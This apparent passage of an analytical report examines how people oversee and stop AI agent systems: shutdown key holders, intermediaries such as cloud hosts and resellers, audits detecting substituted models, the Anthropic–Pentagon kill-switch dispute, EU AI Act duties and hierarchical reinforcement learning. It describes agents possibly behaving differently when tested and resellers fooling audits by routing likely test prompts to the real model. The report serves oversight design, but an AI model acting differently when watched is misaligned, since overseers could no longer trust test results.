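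Local switches don't help a firm when the model's developer has stopped it by mistake. To keep working, the firm needs its old software, another supplier or a downloaded model. These alternatives would also let the firm carry on when the developer was right to stop the model. That is acceptable for a model that handles invoices, where the risk is mainly to the firm's own money. It would be much harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the victims would have had no say in the decision to carry on.

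### Several key holders

Control over a single switch can also be divided among several people. Suppose three people hold keys to it. Each is reachable 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a stop in a given month. If they are independent of one another, the chance of reaching enough of them in an emergency is

- any one suffices: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%
- two must agree: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%
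- all three must agree: 0.9³ = 72.9%

The same calculation, with 1% in place of 90%, gives the chance of a wrongful stop. It is about 3% if any one holder can order a stop alone, 0.03% if two must agree and one in a million if all three must. This slightly overstates the risk because it counts two mistaken orders in the same month as agreement. Requiring two of the three is better on both measures than having a single holder, who would be reachable only 90% of the time and wrong 1% of the time.

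Independence is the weak assumption. Suppose that half of each person's absences come from events that cut off all three at once, such as a network failure, and that half of each person's mistakes come from a false report that convinces all three. Each person is still reachable 90% of the time and still has a 1% chance of error, but the combined figures change:

| Holders needed | Enough reachable, independent | Wrongful stop, independent | Enough reachable, shared causes | Wrongful stop, shared causes |
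|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3% | 95.0% | 2% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 94.2% | 0.5% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 80.8% | 0.5% |

The chance that two holders wrongly stop the system rises about seventeenfold. Requiring the third holder to agree now adds almost no protection, because a report that misleads two of them usually misleads all three.

Real key holders may have even more in common. Three managers at one developer see the same information, answer to the same chief executive and lose the same revenue if they stop the model. If they all live in the United States, they would probably all obey an order like the one in June. An engineer at the developer, an official and a customer representative would make a better group, but they would take longer to agree.

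Stopping and restarting a system may call for different rules because a wrongful stop and a wrongful restart can do different amounts of harm. If a wrongful stop only delays some invoices, any one holder should be able to order a stop. Restarting a system that is still faulty can do much more damage, so at least two holders should have to approve a restart. If they can't be reached, the system stays off for longer, which is the less harmful mistake. The heavily dependent firm, which loses €60,000 a day when its system is off, might reasonably require two holders to approve a stop as well.

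If any key holder can stop the system alone, a stubborn or bribed one can also keep it off indefinitely by ordering a new stop after every restart. The rules could prevent this by allowing each holder only one stop per alert without a second person's support. At the invoice firm, the finance controller, the chief engineer and a senior clerk might each hold a key to the bank connection. Any of them could stop the payments alone, but would need one of the others to restart them.

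## Intermediaries between the overseer and the system

Most overseers depend on an intermediary to stop an AI system or to learn what it did. A developer that wants to stop a model on a cloud company's machines needs that company to act, and a regulator that wants to know what a firm's agents did needs the firm's logs. A finance controller with her own key to the bank connection is an exception, because she can stop the firm's payments without asking anyone.

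An intermediary is a party whose cooperation the overseer needs, either to learn what the system is doing or to get an order to it. The test is whether the overseer could still see and stop the system if that party refused to help. Whether a party is an intermediary therefore depends on who the overseer is.

| Party that refuses | Overseer | Could the overseer still see? | Could the overseer still stop it? |
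|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Developer | No | No |
| Cloud host | Finance controller | Yes, in the firm's own records | Yes, at the bank connection |
| Reseller of access to the model | Developer | Only the reseller's combined traffic | Yes, but for all the reseller's customers at once |
| Routing service, which picks a model for each request | Finance controller | The payments, but not which model read the invoice | Yes, at the bank connection |
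| Deploying firm | Regulator | No | Only through the host or the developer |
| Outside contractor testing a model through the developer's interface | Developer | The requests, but not what the agent does on the contractor's machines | Yes, by closing the contractor's account |

The cloud host is therefore an intermediary for the developer but not for the controller. Her engineers were intermediaries on the Sunday of the duplicate payments, but they no longer filled that role for that purpose once she had a key.

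Few intermediaries openly refuse, but one that is asleep, slow or out of business can do as much damage as one that does. Reid and colleagues warn that controls become harder for a firm to reach as its agents begin to deal with those of other organisations, first under shared rules and then on the open internet, where nobody governs the whole.

### Information on the way up

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party can't see. The invoice firm knows its host and the developer's name, but not who prepared the training data. The developer may not know that the firm exists.

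Fault reports also become fewer at each step toward the developer. Suppose a new version of the model misreads one bank account a day at each of 1,000 firms. If one firm in ten complains to the host, and the host passes on one complaint in ten, the developer hears of ten errors a day and may take them for ordinary mistakes. A daily count of all the complaints would help the developer more than a few forwarded examples.

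Some of this loss is deliberate. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to other companies' models, the developers can't access the accounts where their models run, so they can't see customers' prompts or the replies. Such arrangements protect customers' business secrets, but they also keep a developer from spotting a fraudster who writes to 300 firms at once.

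In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies help regulators by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, enforcing rules. They see these companies as well placed to help because developing and running advanced AI takes a great many chips, relatively few companies rent out chips on that scale, and those companies already keep records of their customers.

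Cloud providers' billing records are a good way to find out who is using a lot of computing power, but they reveal little about what it is used for. They look much the same whether a customer's model is reading invoices or searching for weaknesses in other people's software. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so that none has a record of the total. Regulators would need to combine the records, and they would still need the deployer's help to interpret them.

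Hugging Face ran into a different obstacle after the July breach. It already had the evidence, but its security team wanted AI models to help analyse it. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked the logs because they contained malicious commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a team investigating an attack from someone preparing one. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

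By the test above, the commercial providers were not intermediaries here, because Hugging Face could still read its logs with a downloadable model when they refused. They would have been intermediaries if no downloadable model had been good enough. OpenAI was an intermediary, because Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own evidence which model was behind the attack and learned this five days later, when OpenAI published it.

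OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for sharing data under technical controls, suggests that customers attach verifiable proof of where such logs come from and who is analysing them, so that the provider could make a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own approach. Proof of origin alone would also not be enough, since an attacker who has broken into a company's systems might send requests from there too. A provider could more simply approve security teams in advance and agree with them on a way to confirm by telephone that an incident is under way.

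### Orders on the way down

Suppose the developer discovers that its model misreads bank details and orders customers to stop using it for payments. The order goes to the host, which passes it to a reseller, which passes it to the invoice firm's engineers, who must pass it to the agents. If each of the three passes on a stop order 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the order gets through with probability

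0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

About one order in seven never arrives, although every party is fairly reliable.

Now suppose that the developer can also send the order straight to the firm's gateway, and that this direct channel works 80% of the time. It is worse than any of the three parties. But the order now fails only if both routes fail, so it gets through with probability

1 − (1 − 0.86) × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 97%.

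Without the direct channel, each of the three companies would have to pass on 99% of orders to achieve the same result. Building a direct channel, even a mediocre one, may well be easier than making three separate companies that reliable.

However, the second route must be independent of the first. Suppose a network failure blocks both routes 5% of the time, and these failures are among those already counted for each route. Each route is still as reliable as before, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 94%. A direct channel that runs through the same cloud as the ordinary one would therefore be a poor choice.

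Confirmation also helps. If the agents' gateway must acknowledge the order, and the developer resends it once when no acknowledgement arrives, the three-party chain alone delivers about 98% of orders. This assumes the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which isn't true if the reseller has gone out of business.

Each party also adds delay. If each of the three takes 20 minutes, the order arrives after an hour, during which the firm pays a hundred invoices. With a direct message that takes three minutes, the firm would pay only five before the order arrived.

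Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) considers orders that lose some of their content at each level of an organisation, rather than arriving intact or not at all. If each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what a superior intends, only *a*ⁿ of the original intention survives *n* levels down. With *a* at 90%, about 66% is left after four levels. Williamson used this loss to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient.

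The invoice firm could suffer the same kind of loss. Suppose the developer writes, "Stop paying any supplier whose bank details the model has read since Monday." The host shortens this to a warning about new bank details, and the reseller mentions it in a newsletter under "known issues". The engineers then stop payments only to new suppliers, while the agents keep paying existing suppliers at wrongly copied account numbers. An order that software can check, such as a list of affected model versions and dates, would be less likely to be distorted than a paragraph that each company rewrites.

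Restoring a service can also take longer through intermediaries. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic was still rolling it out on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes the company's promise to do so "as quickly as possible". Cloud customers therefore had to wait longer than those who had bought directly from Anthropic.

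### Doubt about which model is answering

An intermediary can obey every order and still leave the overseer monitoring the wrong system. If a reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the one the invoice firm tested, the firm's test results no longer apply to its agents. A recall of the original model might not reach those agents, and a recall of the substitute would seem not to apply to them.

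Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check this from outside. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, the address at which a company sells access to it. Because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways, the auditor collects several answers to each and compares the two collections. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the trusted copy and the endpoint is

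*A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average count for pairs from the trusted copy, *B* the average for pairs from the endpoint, and *C* the average for pairs with one answer from each. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *A* and *B* are both 12 but *C* is only 9, the distance is 6. The auditor then checks how often two collections from the trusted copy alone would differ by that much.

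In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run trusted copies for comparison. The test flagged 11 endpoints. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have flagged fewer than one on average if all 31 had been faithful. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A company whose endpoint is flagged may have swapped the model, but it may instead have compressed the weights to save computing, added a hidden watermark to the text or misapplied a setting. The size of the difference matters more to an overseer than its cause, and some endpoints differed more from the trusted copy than an entirely different model would have.

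Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later showed the limits of such tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version of the same model. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the same approach had distinguished different models about 98% of the time in earlier work. They also point out that a dishonest provider could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name is even less useful, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one.

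A model may also change after the firm has checked it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes from the probabilities that some providers report for each piece of text a model generates. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. They estimate that monitoring an endpoint this way costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. They had no independent record of actual changes, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

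*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for those probabilities by using prompts whose answers shift with even tiny changes to a model. Researchers tested it on 131 endpoints at 34 providers. Neither method would detect a reseller that had served the wrong model from the start.

The most worrying results concern unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and compared the answers with a library of "fingerprints" from known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised.

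In a trial with known models, the fingerprints wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so chance should account for less than one of the 11. But four of the mismatches don't look like fraud, because the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which is unlikely to save the reseller money. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a suspicion but doesn't prove which model answered or what the seller intended. They chose the three services for their popularity and range, so the result is weak evidence about other resellers and no evidence about official clouds like the invoice firm's.

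An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the developer's own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprints had identified the right model at all three. The cause is unknown, though a reseller that cuts short a model's reasoning or adds hidden instructions might produce such a drop. A firm that checks only which model it is using can miss changes that an intermediary makes to how the model runs.

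By October 2026, audits had become very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly prompt a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies serve as a fingerprint. Across 16 models, the method detected most complete substitutions with 250 requests. Those requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

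A partial substitution is harder to detect. If a reseller sends a share *s* of requests to a substitute, the frequency of any answer is

(1 − *s*) × its frequency in the real model + *s* × its frequency in the substitute.

Suppose the real model picks 7 in 60% of cases and the substitute in 20%. Over 50 requests, the auditor should see about 30 sevens if the real model answers them all and about 10 if the substitute does, a difference that is easy to detect. If only a quarter of the requests go to the substitute, the auditor should see about 25 sevens, which the real model could easily produce by chance.

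Miao and colleagues also found that the test can flag the right model if a setting has changed or an instruction has been added, and that it can't identify the cause. After a flag, the invoice firm should therefore ask questions before it cancels a contract. The firm could add 250 audit requests to the 12,000 it already makes each day, an increase of about 2%. It should also mix in a few dozen old invoices whose correct details it knows. A reseller would struggle to tell these from the day's real invoices, and errors in the results would reveal a loss of accuracy even if the model's name were right.

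### Conflicting interests

Resellers can make more money by substituting a cheaper model. Suppose a reseller charges the invoice firm €0.01 a request and pays the developer €0.008. On 12,000 requests a day, it earns €24. With a substitute that costs €0.002 a request, it earns €96 a day, or €2,160 more over 30 days. If the substitute misreads even a few bank account numbers, the firm loses more than it overpays.

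The firm could hire an outside tester, but the tester might collude with the reseller. Jean Tirole analyses this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to find out how difficult an agent's task is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the task was easier than the agent admits, and can conceal that proof but not forge it. If the supervisor conceals it, the agent keeps money that the principal would otherwise have saved, so the agent can offer the supervisor a share.

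The principal can prevent such a deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay for silence, or by reducing what the agent gains from concealment. Both cost the principal something, so a supervisor who might take a bribe is worth less to it than an honest one, even if no bribe is ever paid.

In the reseller's case, the tester is the supervisor and the reseller is the agent. If the firm offers €3,000 for proof of a substitution, the tester gains more by reporting it than by accepting the reseller's €2,160 monthly gain as a bribe. But a reseller that cheats 100 such customers gains €216,000 a month, and can offer far more for silence than any one customer would offer for proof. The customers could pool their rewards, or several of them could hire different testers, so that the reseller would have to bribe every tester. They could also reduce the gain from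 cheating by holding back part of each payment until an audit finds no substitution.

A conflict of interest doesn't always distort someone's work. Percy Liang, who helped develop the 2024 test, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited with it. Together's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses Liang's connection to the company and states that Together saw no results before publication. The code was also released, so others could repeat the audits.

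Amazon, another example, has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose if customers or the government lost confidence in Fable 5. Its researchers still reported the weakness that led to the suspension. Hosts may be more useful to regulators than their commercial interests suggest, though one case is weak evidence for relying on them.

### Claude inside US military systems

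A 2026 US court case depended on whether a developer can access a model that its customer runs. WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US government for national security work and had partnered with contractors such as Palantir since 2024. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that act without human oversight, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses".

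The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how their dispute began. CNA's *Anthropic's case against the government* reports the Pentagon's version, in which tensions rose after an Anthropic executive called someone at Palantir to ask whether Claude had been used in a US raid in Venezuela. Anthropic's complaint doesn't mention such a call. If the call took place, it clearly shows information failing to reach the developer through an intermediary, because Anthropic had to ask a contractor how its own model had been used.

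In late February and early March 2026, the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved to ban its products from military systems. According to The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*, the government argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines.

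Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", alter its functions or shut off access, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April the company told an appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, it had no visibility into the model and no kill switch. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also argued that the Pentagon can test models before deployment.

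If these statements are accurate, the Pentagon is an intermediary between Anthropic and the deployed Claude, and it can switch off its own copy without going through Anthropic. The statements come from a company with an obvious interest in the matter, but they are consistent with how classified networks are supposed to be cut off from outsiders.

A developer without a switch still has influence because it trained the model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority read "manipulate" in the law to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whether or not the company meant any harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government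 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The ruling doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch, because the ruling concerns power that a developer uses before delivery. Testing gives the Pentagon some protection, but it can't reveal every refusal that might occur in situations nobody tried. However, the same reasoning could apply to any safety training a customer dislikes, since all such training changes what a model will do.

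A federal judge in California had reached a different result a month earlier, under a different law. The judge set aside a parallel designation on 27 August because that law requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Anthropic has since asked the Washington court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

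An army has good reason to refuse a remote switch that a supplier, or someone who had hacked the supplier, could use in the middle of an operation. But without one, nobody outside the military can withdraw a faulty model from its systems, so the military has to detect and stop faults itself, and it may not be able to do so quickly. WTOP News' *AI company Anthropic sues Trump administration* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude because the model was deeply embedded in classified systems, including some used in the war with Iran. Six months may be reasonable for a non-urgent replacement, but it would be far too long if Claude had begun to misidentify targets.

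### How European law divides the duties

The EU AI Act tries to leave no duty unassigned among the parties. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the public authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. In both cases the authority hears directly from the deployer rather than through the provider. But both reports depend on the deployer noticing the fault and disclosing it.

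Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then hands over the provider's duties for that system but must supply information and technical help, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

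Suppose the invoice firm adapted a general office assistant to rank job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The firm would become the provider as well as the deployer. If the assistant's maker had ruled out such uses, the firm would take on all the duties without a right under this article to the documents it needs to meet them. This protects a maker who never agreed to the risk and should discourage the firm from going ahead, but it doesn't protect the applicants if the firm does so anyway.

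Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Of the Act's provisions, this one best addresses the accountability horizon, because it obliges a provider to secure its suppliers' cooperation before anything goes wrong. However, it covers only suppliers the provider deals with directly. The duty to keep logs has a similar gap, since a deployer must keep only the logs under its own control and the host may hold the rest.

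The invoice firm can't rely on these postponed duties, which probably won't cover its system anyway. Its contract therefore has to provide for notice before the model changes, access to the host's logs, permission to run audits, and a phone number for someone who can act on weekends. A large cloud company may refuse to change its standard terms for a customer of this size. If it does, the firm should at least keep its own logs and its own switch to cut the bank connection, since it can do both without anyone else's consent.

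## Fixed tools and learned subordinates

An order that gets past the host, the reseller and the firm's engineers still needs a component to carry it out. In the invoice firm, a paying agent sends an account number, an amount and a date to the bank's payment interface, which accepts the instruction or returns an error code. The interface is a fixed tool, a component whose response to each command is listed in a specification. The paying agent is a learned subordinate, an agent that works under another's direction and whose behaviour comes from training. The orchestrator can tell it to "pay the urgent invoices first", but no specification lists what it will do in response.

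A learned subordinate is one whose behaviour came from training, even if that behaviour stopped changing long ago. It is still learning only if its behaviour keeps changing in use. The firm's agents are learned but no longer learning, because the weights of the model they run on stay the same from one invoice to the next. Whoever commands a learned subordinate has to find out by trial what an order does, and if the subordinate is still learning, the results of those trials go out of date.

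A specification also makes clear who is at fault. If the bank's interface pays €420 when instructed to pay €4,200, the manual shows that the bank made the mistake. If a payment agent told to "pay the urgent invoices first" withholds payment from a small supplier that is close to bankruptcy, no document shows whether the agent erred or the order was poor.

### Hard cases

| Component | Behaviour from training? | Changes in use? | Class |
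|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | Fixed tool |
| Frozen image classifier | Yes | No | Learned, though barely an agent |
| Frozen language model that writes its own memory file | Yes | Yes, through the file | Still learning |
| Model that its developer replaces overnight under the same name | Yes | No, but it changes between one day and the next | Learned, and a new subordinate after each replacement |

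A thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the heating on without anyone's approval, so it acts more independently than many AI agents do. It is still a fixed tool, because its manual gives the temperature at which it will switch. A thermostat that adapts to a household's habits is not fixed in this way, because the owner can't tell from the manual when the heating will come on on a given day, even if the manufacturer has written down the rule by which it adapts.

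A specification has to be something a person can consult before giving a command and use afterwards to check what the component did. The image classifier's weights don't meet this requirement, even though they completely determine its answers. Suppose it sorts scanned pages into invoices, delivery notes and everything else. Using the weights to find its answer for a page just means running the classifier. The weights don't define which pages *ought* to count as invoices, so nobody can check an answer against them. The classifier takes no actions, so it is a subordinate only in a loose sense, but engineers have to test it as they would any other learned component.

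The memory file is harder to classify. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers writes in its file, "This supplier complained about late payment. Pay on receipt." The next week, the same order from the orchestrator leads to an earlier payment, although the agent's weights haven't changed. If the firm's staff write the file, it is fair to treat it as input, because it is part of the order. But when the agent writes it, the orchestrator sends the same words and gets a different response, so for the purpose of giving orders the agent is still learning. An engineer can read the file and delete a line, which is much easier than finding and removing what a model has learned in its weights.

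Nothing the firm's agents did caused the overnight replacement, so the model isn't still learning. But the records made before it describe a different subordinate. If the firm knows the date of the replacement, it can repeat its tests and start new records, which makes the change easier to handle than gradual learning. If the developer gives no notice, the records mix two subordinates without showing when the change happened.

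### Giving orders without a specification

In practice, an order to a learned subordinate means whatever it causes the subordinate to do, which depends on more than its wording. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that creates a subordinate for each part of a task by choosing its instruction, background information, tools and model. One experiment varied only the background information, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of realistic problems for AI assistants. The system solved 43 tasks when subordinates received the instruction alone, 42 when they also received everything the orchestrator knew, and 48 when the orchestrator picked out the relevant parts. With so few tasks, chance may explain some of the difference. The bank's interface would have responded identically in all three conditions, because it reads only the fields in its manual.

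The wording of an order can also spoil a check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFlow*, trained an orchestrator on examples of delegation that had led to correct answers. They then had a language model screen the examples for orders that presented an unproven claim as fact, steered a checking agent towards an expected answer, or lost information on the way. They kept 712 of 2,257 examples for a second round of training. A calculator returns the same sum whatever its user hopes for, but a matching agent told to "confirm that this invoice agrees with the delivery note" may be more likely to confirm it than one told to "compare these documents".

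Tests also reveal less about a learned agent than about a fixed rule. If a rule sends every invoice above €10,000 to a clerk, an engineer can learn nearly everything about it by trying €9,999.99, €10,000 and €10,000.01, because by specification only the amount matters. A learned approving agent might also respond to the language of the invoice or to the words "final reminder", and nobody has a list of everything it responds to.

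The engineer can therefore only sample. Suppose a reading agent handles 300 old invoices without a mistake. An agent that errs on 1% of invoices would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

At 2,400 invoices a day, that agent would make 24 mistakes daily. To rule out more than one mistake a day with the same confidence, the firm would need to test it on about 7,200 invoices, or three days of work, without finding an error. Even then, the result would apply only to invoices like those in the test.

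A learned subordinate fills the gaps in its orders. For example, an order from the orchestrator to "clear the backlog by five o'clock" doesn't specify what to do with invoices that lack a delivery note. A fixed tool would return an error or do whatever its manual prescribes for a missing field. A learned approving agent would respond in a way determined by its training. It may approve the invoices unchecked if training rewarded finished tasks, or pass hundreds of them to a clerk if training rewarded caution. In this sense the agent brings its own aims to the order, whether or not it has anything that should be called a wish.

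Longer orders close some gaps, but each added sentence has gaps too. As with the approval limit, a fixed tool is a safer way to prevent the few things that must never happen. For example, a bank setting can refuse payments to accounts that no clerk has confirmed.

The hardest difference to deal with is that a learned subordinate may behave differently when it is being watched. Training can make a model's behaviour depend on any feature of its input, including signs of a test. Suppose the firm's test invoices carry last year's dates, and an agent errs on 0.1% of invoices with old dates but on 2% of current ones. Based on the tests, the firm would expect two or three mistakes a day, but it would get 48. The agent may simply have had more practice on older documents, without hiding anything.

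Fixed tools can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But someone had to write that rule, and investigators could look for it in the code. A similar rule in a model's weights is much harder to find. The firm's best check is to review a random sample of real payments after the agents have made them, because the agents could not tell at the time which payments would be checked.

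### Feudal learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager policy sets goals and a worker policy acts to reach them. This is the clearest setting for studying a learned subordinate, because every part of it is defined mathematically.

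An early version is Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Each manager in their hierarchy receives tasks from the level above, sets tasks for the level below, and follows two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager must reward its subordinates for doing as it ordered, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Under information hiding, each level should know only as much as its own choices require, so a subordinate doesn't know what task its manager received, and the level above doesn't know how the manager got the task done.

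Reward hiding lets workers learn their jobs before the manager has learned to use them. A reading agent ordered to read page two earns its reward for doing so, even if the total was on page three, and the manager takes the blame for the useless order. But such a worker carries out a mistaken order as readily as a sensible one. If the orchestrator ordered a paying agent trained this way to pay the packaging supplier's second invoice, the agent would earn its full reward for the duplicate payment. An overseer of a feudal system therefore has to watch the managers most closely.

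Information hiding reduces the detail each level has to handle, but it also hides the reasons for a result. If everything above the orchestrator receives only the message "batch paid", the finance controller can't tell whether the matching agents compared the documents or skipped them.

### How a learning worker changes the manager's world

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a method that trains a manager and a worker together, and uses it to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes and past obstacles. At regular intervals the manager sets a goal, a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The worker moves the legs, and after each step it receives a reward equal to minus the remaining distance to the goal. If the goal is four metres to the east and the robot covers one, three metres remain. The manager's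 reward comes from the task itself, such as reaching the end of the maze, so HIRO follows the rule of reward hiding.

What happens after the manager gives an order depends on the worker and on the physical world. Let *s* be the present situation, *g* the goal, *a* the worker's action and *s*′ the next situation. The worker's policy μ gives the probability of each action, and *f* gives the probability of each result of that action. If the worker takes a single step, the manager's transition function, meaning the probability that goal *g* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′, is

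*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *g*) = Σₐ μ(*a* | *s*, *g*) × *f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all the actions the worker might take. If the worker takes *k* steps before the manager's next decision, the function becomes

*P*(*s*ₖ | *s*₀, *g*₀) = Σ ∏ μ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) × *f*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

The product runs over steps *i* = 0 to *k* − 1, and the sum over every possible sequence of actions and intermediate situations. After each step, the remaining goal is *g*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁.

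The laws of physics, *f*, never change, but the manager's transition function also includes the worker's policy, μ. Whenever the worker learns, the manager's environment changes, and the same goal in the same situation starts to have different results. These differences compound because μ is applied at every step. If a retrained worker has a 95% chance of acting as the old one did at each step, only about 60% of ten-step runs will go as before.

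The same thing can happen with orders in plain language. Suppose the orchestrator can tell a reading agent to be "thorough" or "fast", and a reading succeeds if the correct details arrive within a minute. The agent is still learning. It once succeeded 60% of the time with "thorough" and 70% with "fast", but it now succeeds 90% and 50% of the time. If 80% of the orchestrator's records are old, its estimates are

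- "thorough": 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%
- "fast": 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

The records show no difference between two orders that are now 40 percentage points apart. If more than 80% of the records were old, the orchestrator would prefer "fast", the worse order.

New records correct this slowly, because the orchestrator gets them only for the orders it gives. Suppose it starts with 800 old records of each order and always gives the order with the better average. It will keep giving "fast" until that order's average has fallen from 70% to 60%, which takes another 800 readings. At a hundred invoices an hour, those readings take eight hours and result in 320 more failures than "thorough" would have caused.

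### HIRO's remedy and its limits

The manager could throw away its old records, but it would then have to learn everything again after each change in the worker. HIRO keeps the records and changes the goals written in them. For each old record, it looks for the goal under which today's worker would most likely have acted as the old worker did. Formally, it replaces the old goal with the goal *g̃* that maximises

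μ(*a*₀ | *s*₀, *g̃*₀) × μ(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g̃*₁) × … × μ(*a*ₖ₋₁ | *s*ₖ₋₁, *g̃*ₖ₋₁),

where μ is now today's policy and the actions and situations come from the old record. Trying every possible goal would take too long, so HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change the robot actually achieved, and eight random goals centred on that change.

The reading agent shows why this works. Suppose a reading succeeds 95% of the time if the agent reads the invoice twice and 45% if it reads it once. The success rates in the example then follow from how often the agent reads twice:

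| | Reads twice when told "thorough" | Reads twice when told "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Old worker | 30% | 50% |
| Today's worker | 90% | 10% |

In one old record, the agent received the order "fast", read the invoice twice and succeeded. Today's worker reads twice 90% of the time under "thorough" but only 10% of the time under "fast", so the record now counts as a success for "thorough". By the same rule, records with only one reading count towards "fast". The estimated success rates are then 95% for "thorough" and 45% for "fast", and the orchestrator chooses correctly. These estimates slightly exaggerate the difference because the rule ignores that today's worker sometimes reads only once under "thorough".

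In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, training without the correction often worked fairly well. The correction made a significant difference in the two hardest tasks. In one, the robot had to push a block out of its way, and in the other it had to push a block into a chasm to use as a bridge. With the correction, the robot reached its target in 92% of attempts at the first task and 66% at the second.

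Relabelling repairs the manager's records of what the worker used to do, but it can't supply records of things the worker had never done. If the reading agent has since learned to look up a supplier's bank details in the firm's files, the manager can't tell from old records how well that works. Relabelling also fails when no order would make today's worker behave like the old one. If the agent now always reads twice, an old record of a single reading fits neither order, yet the rule still assigns it to one of them.

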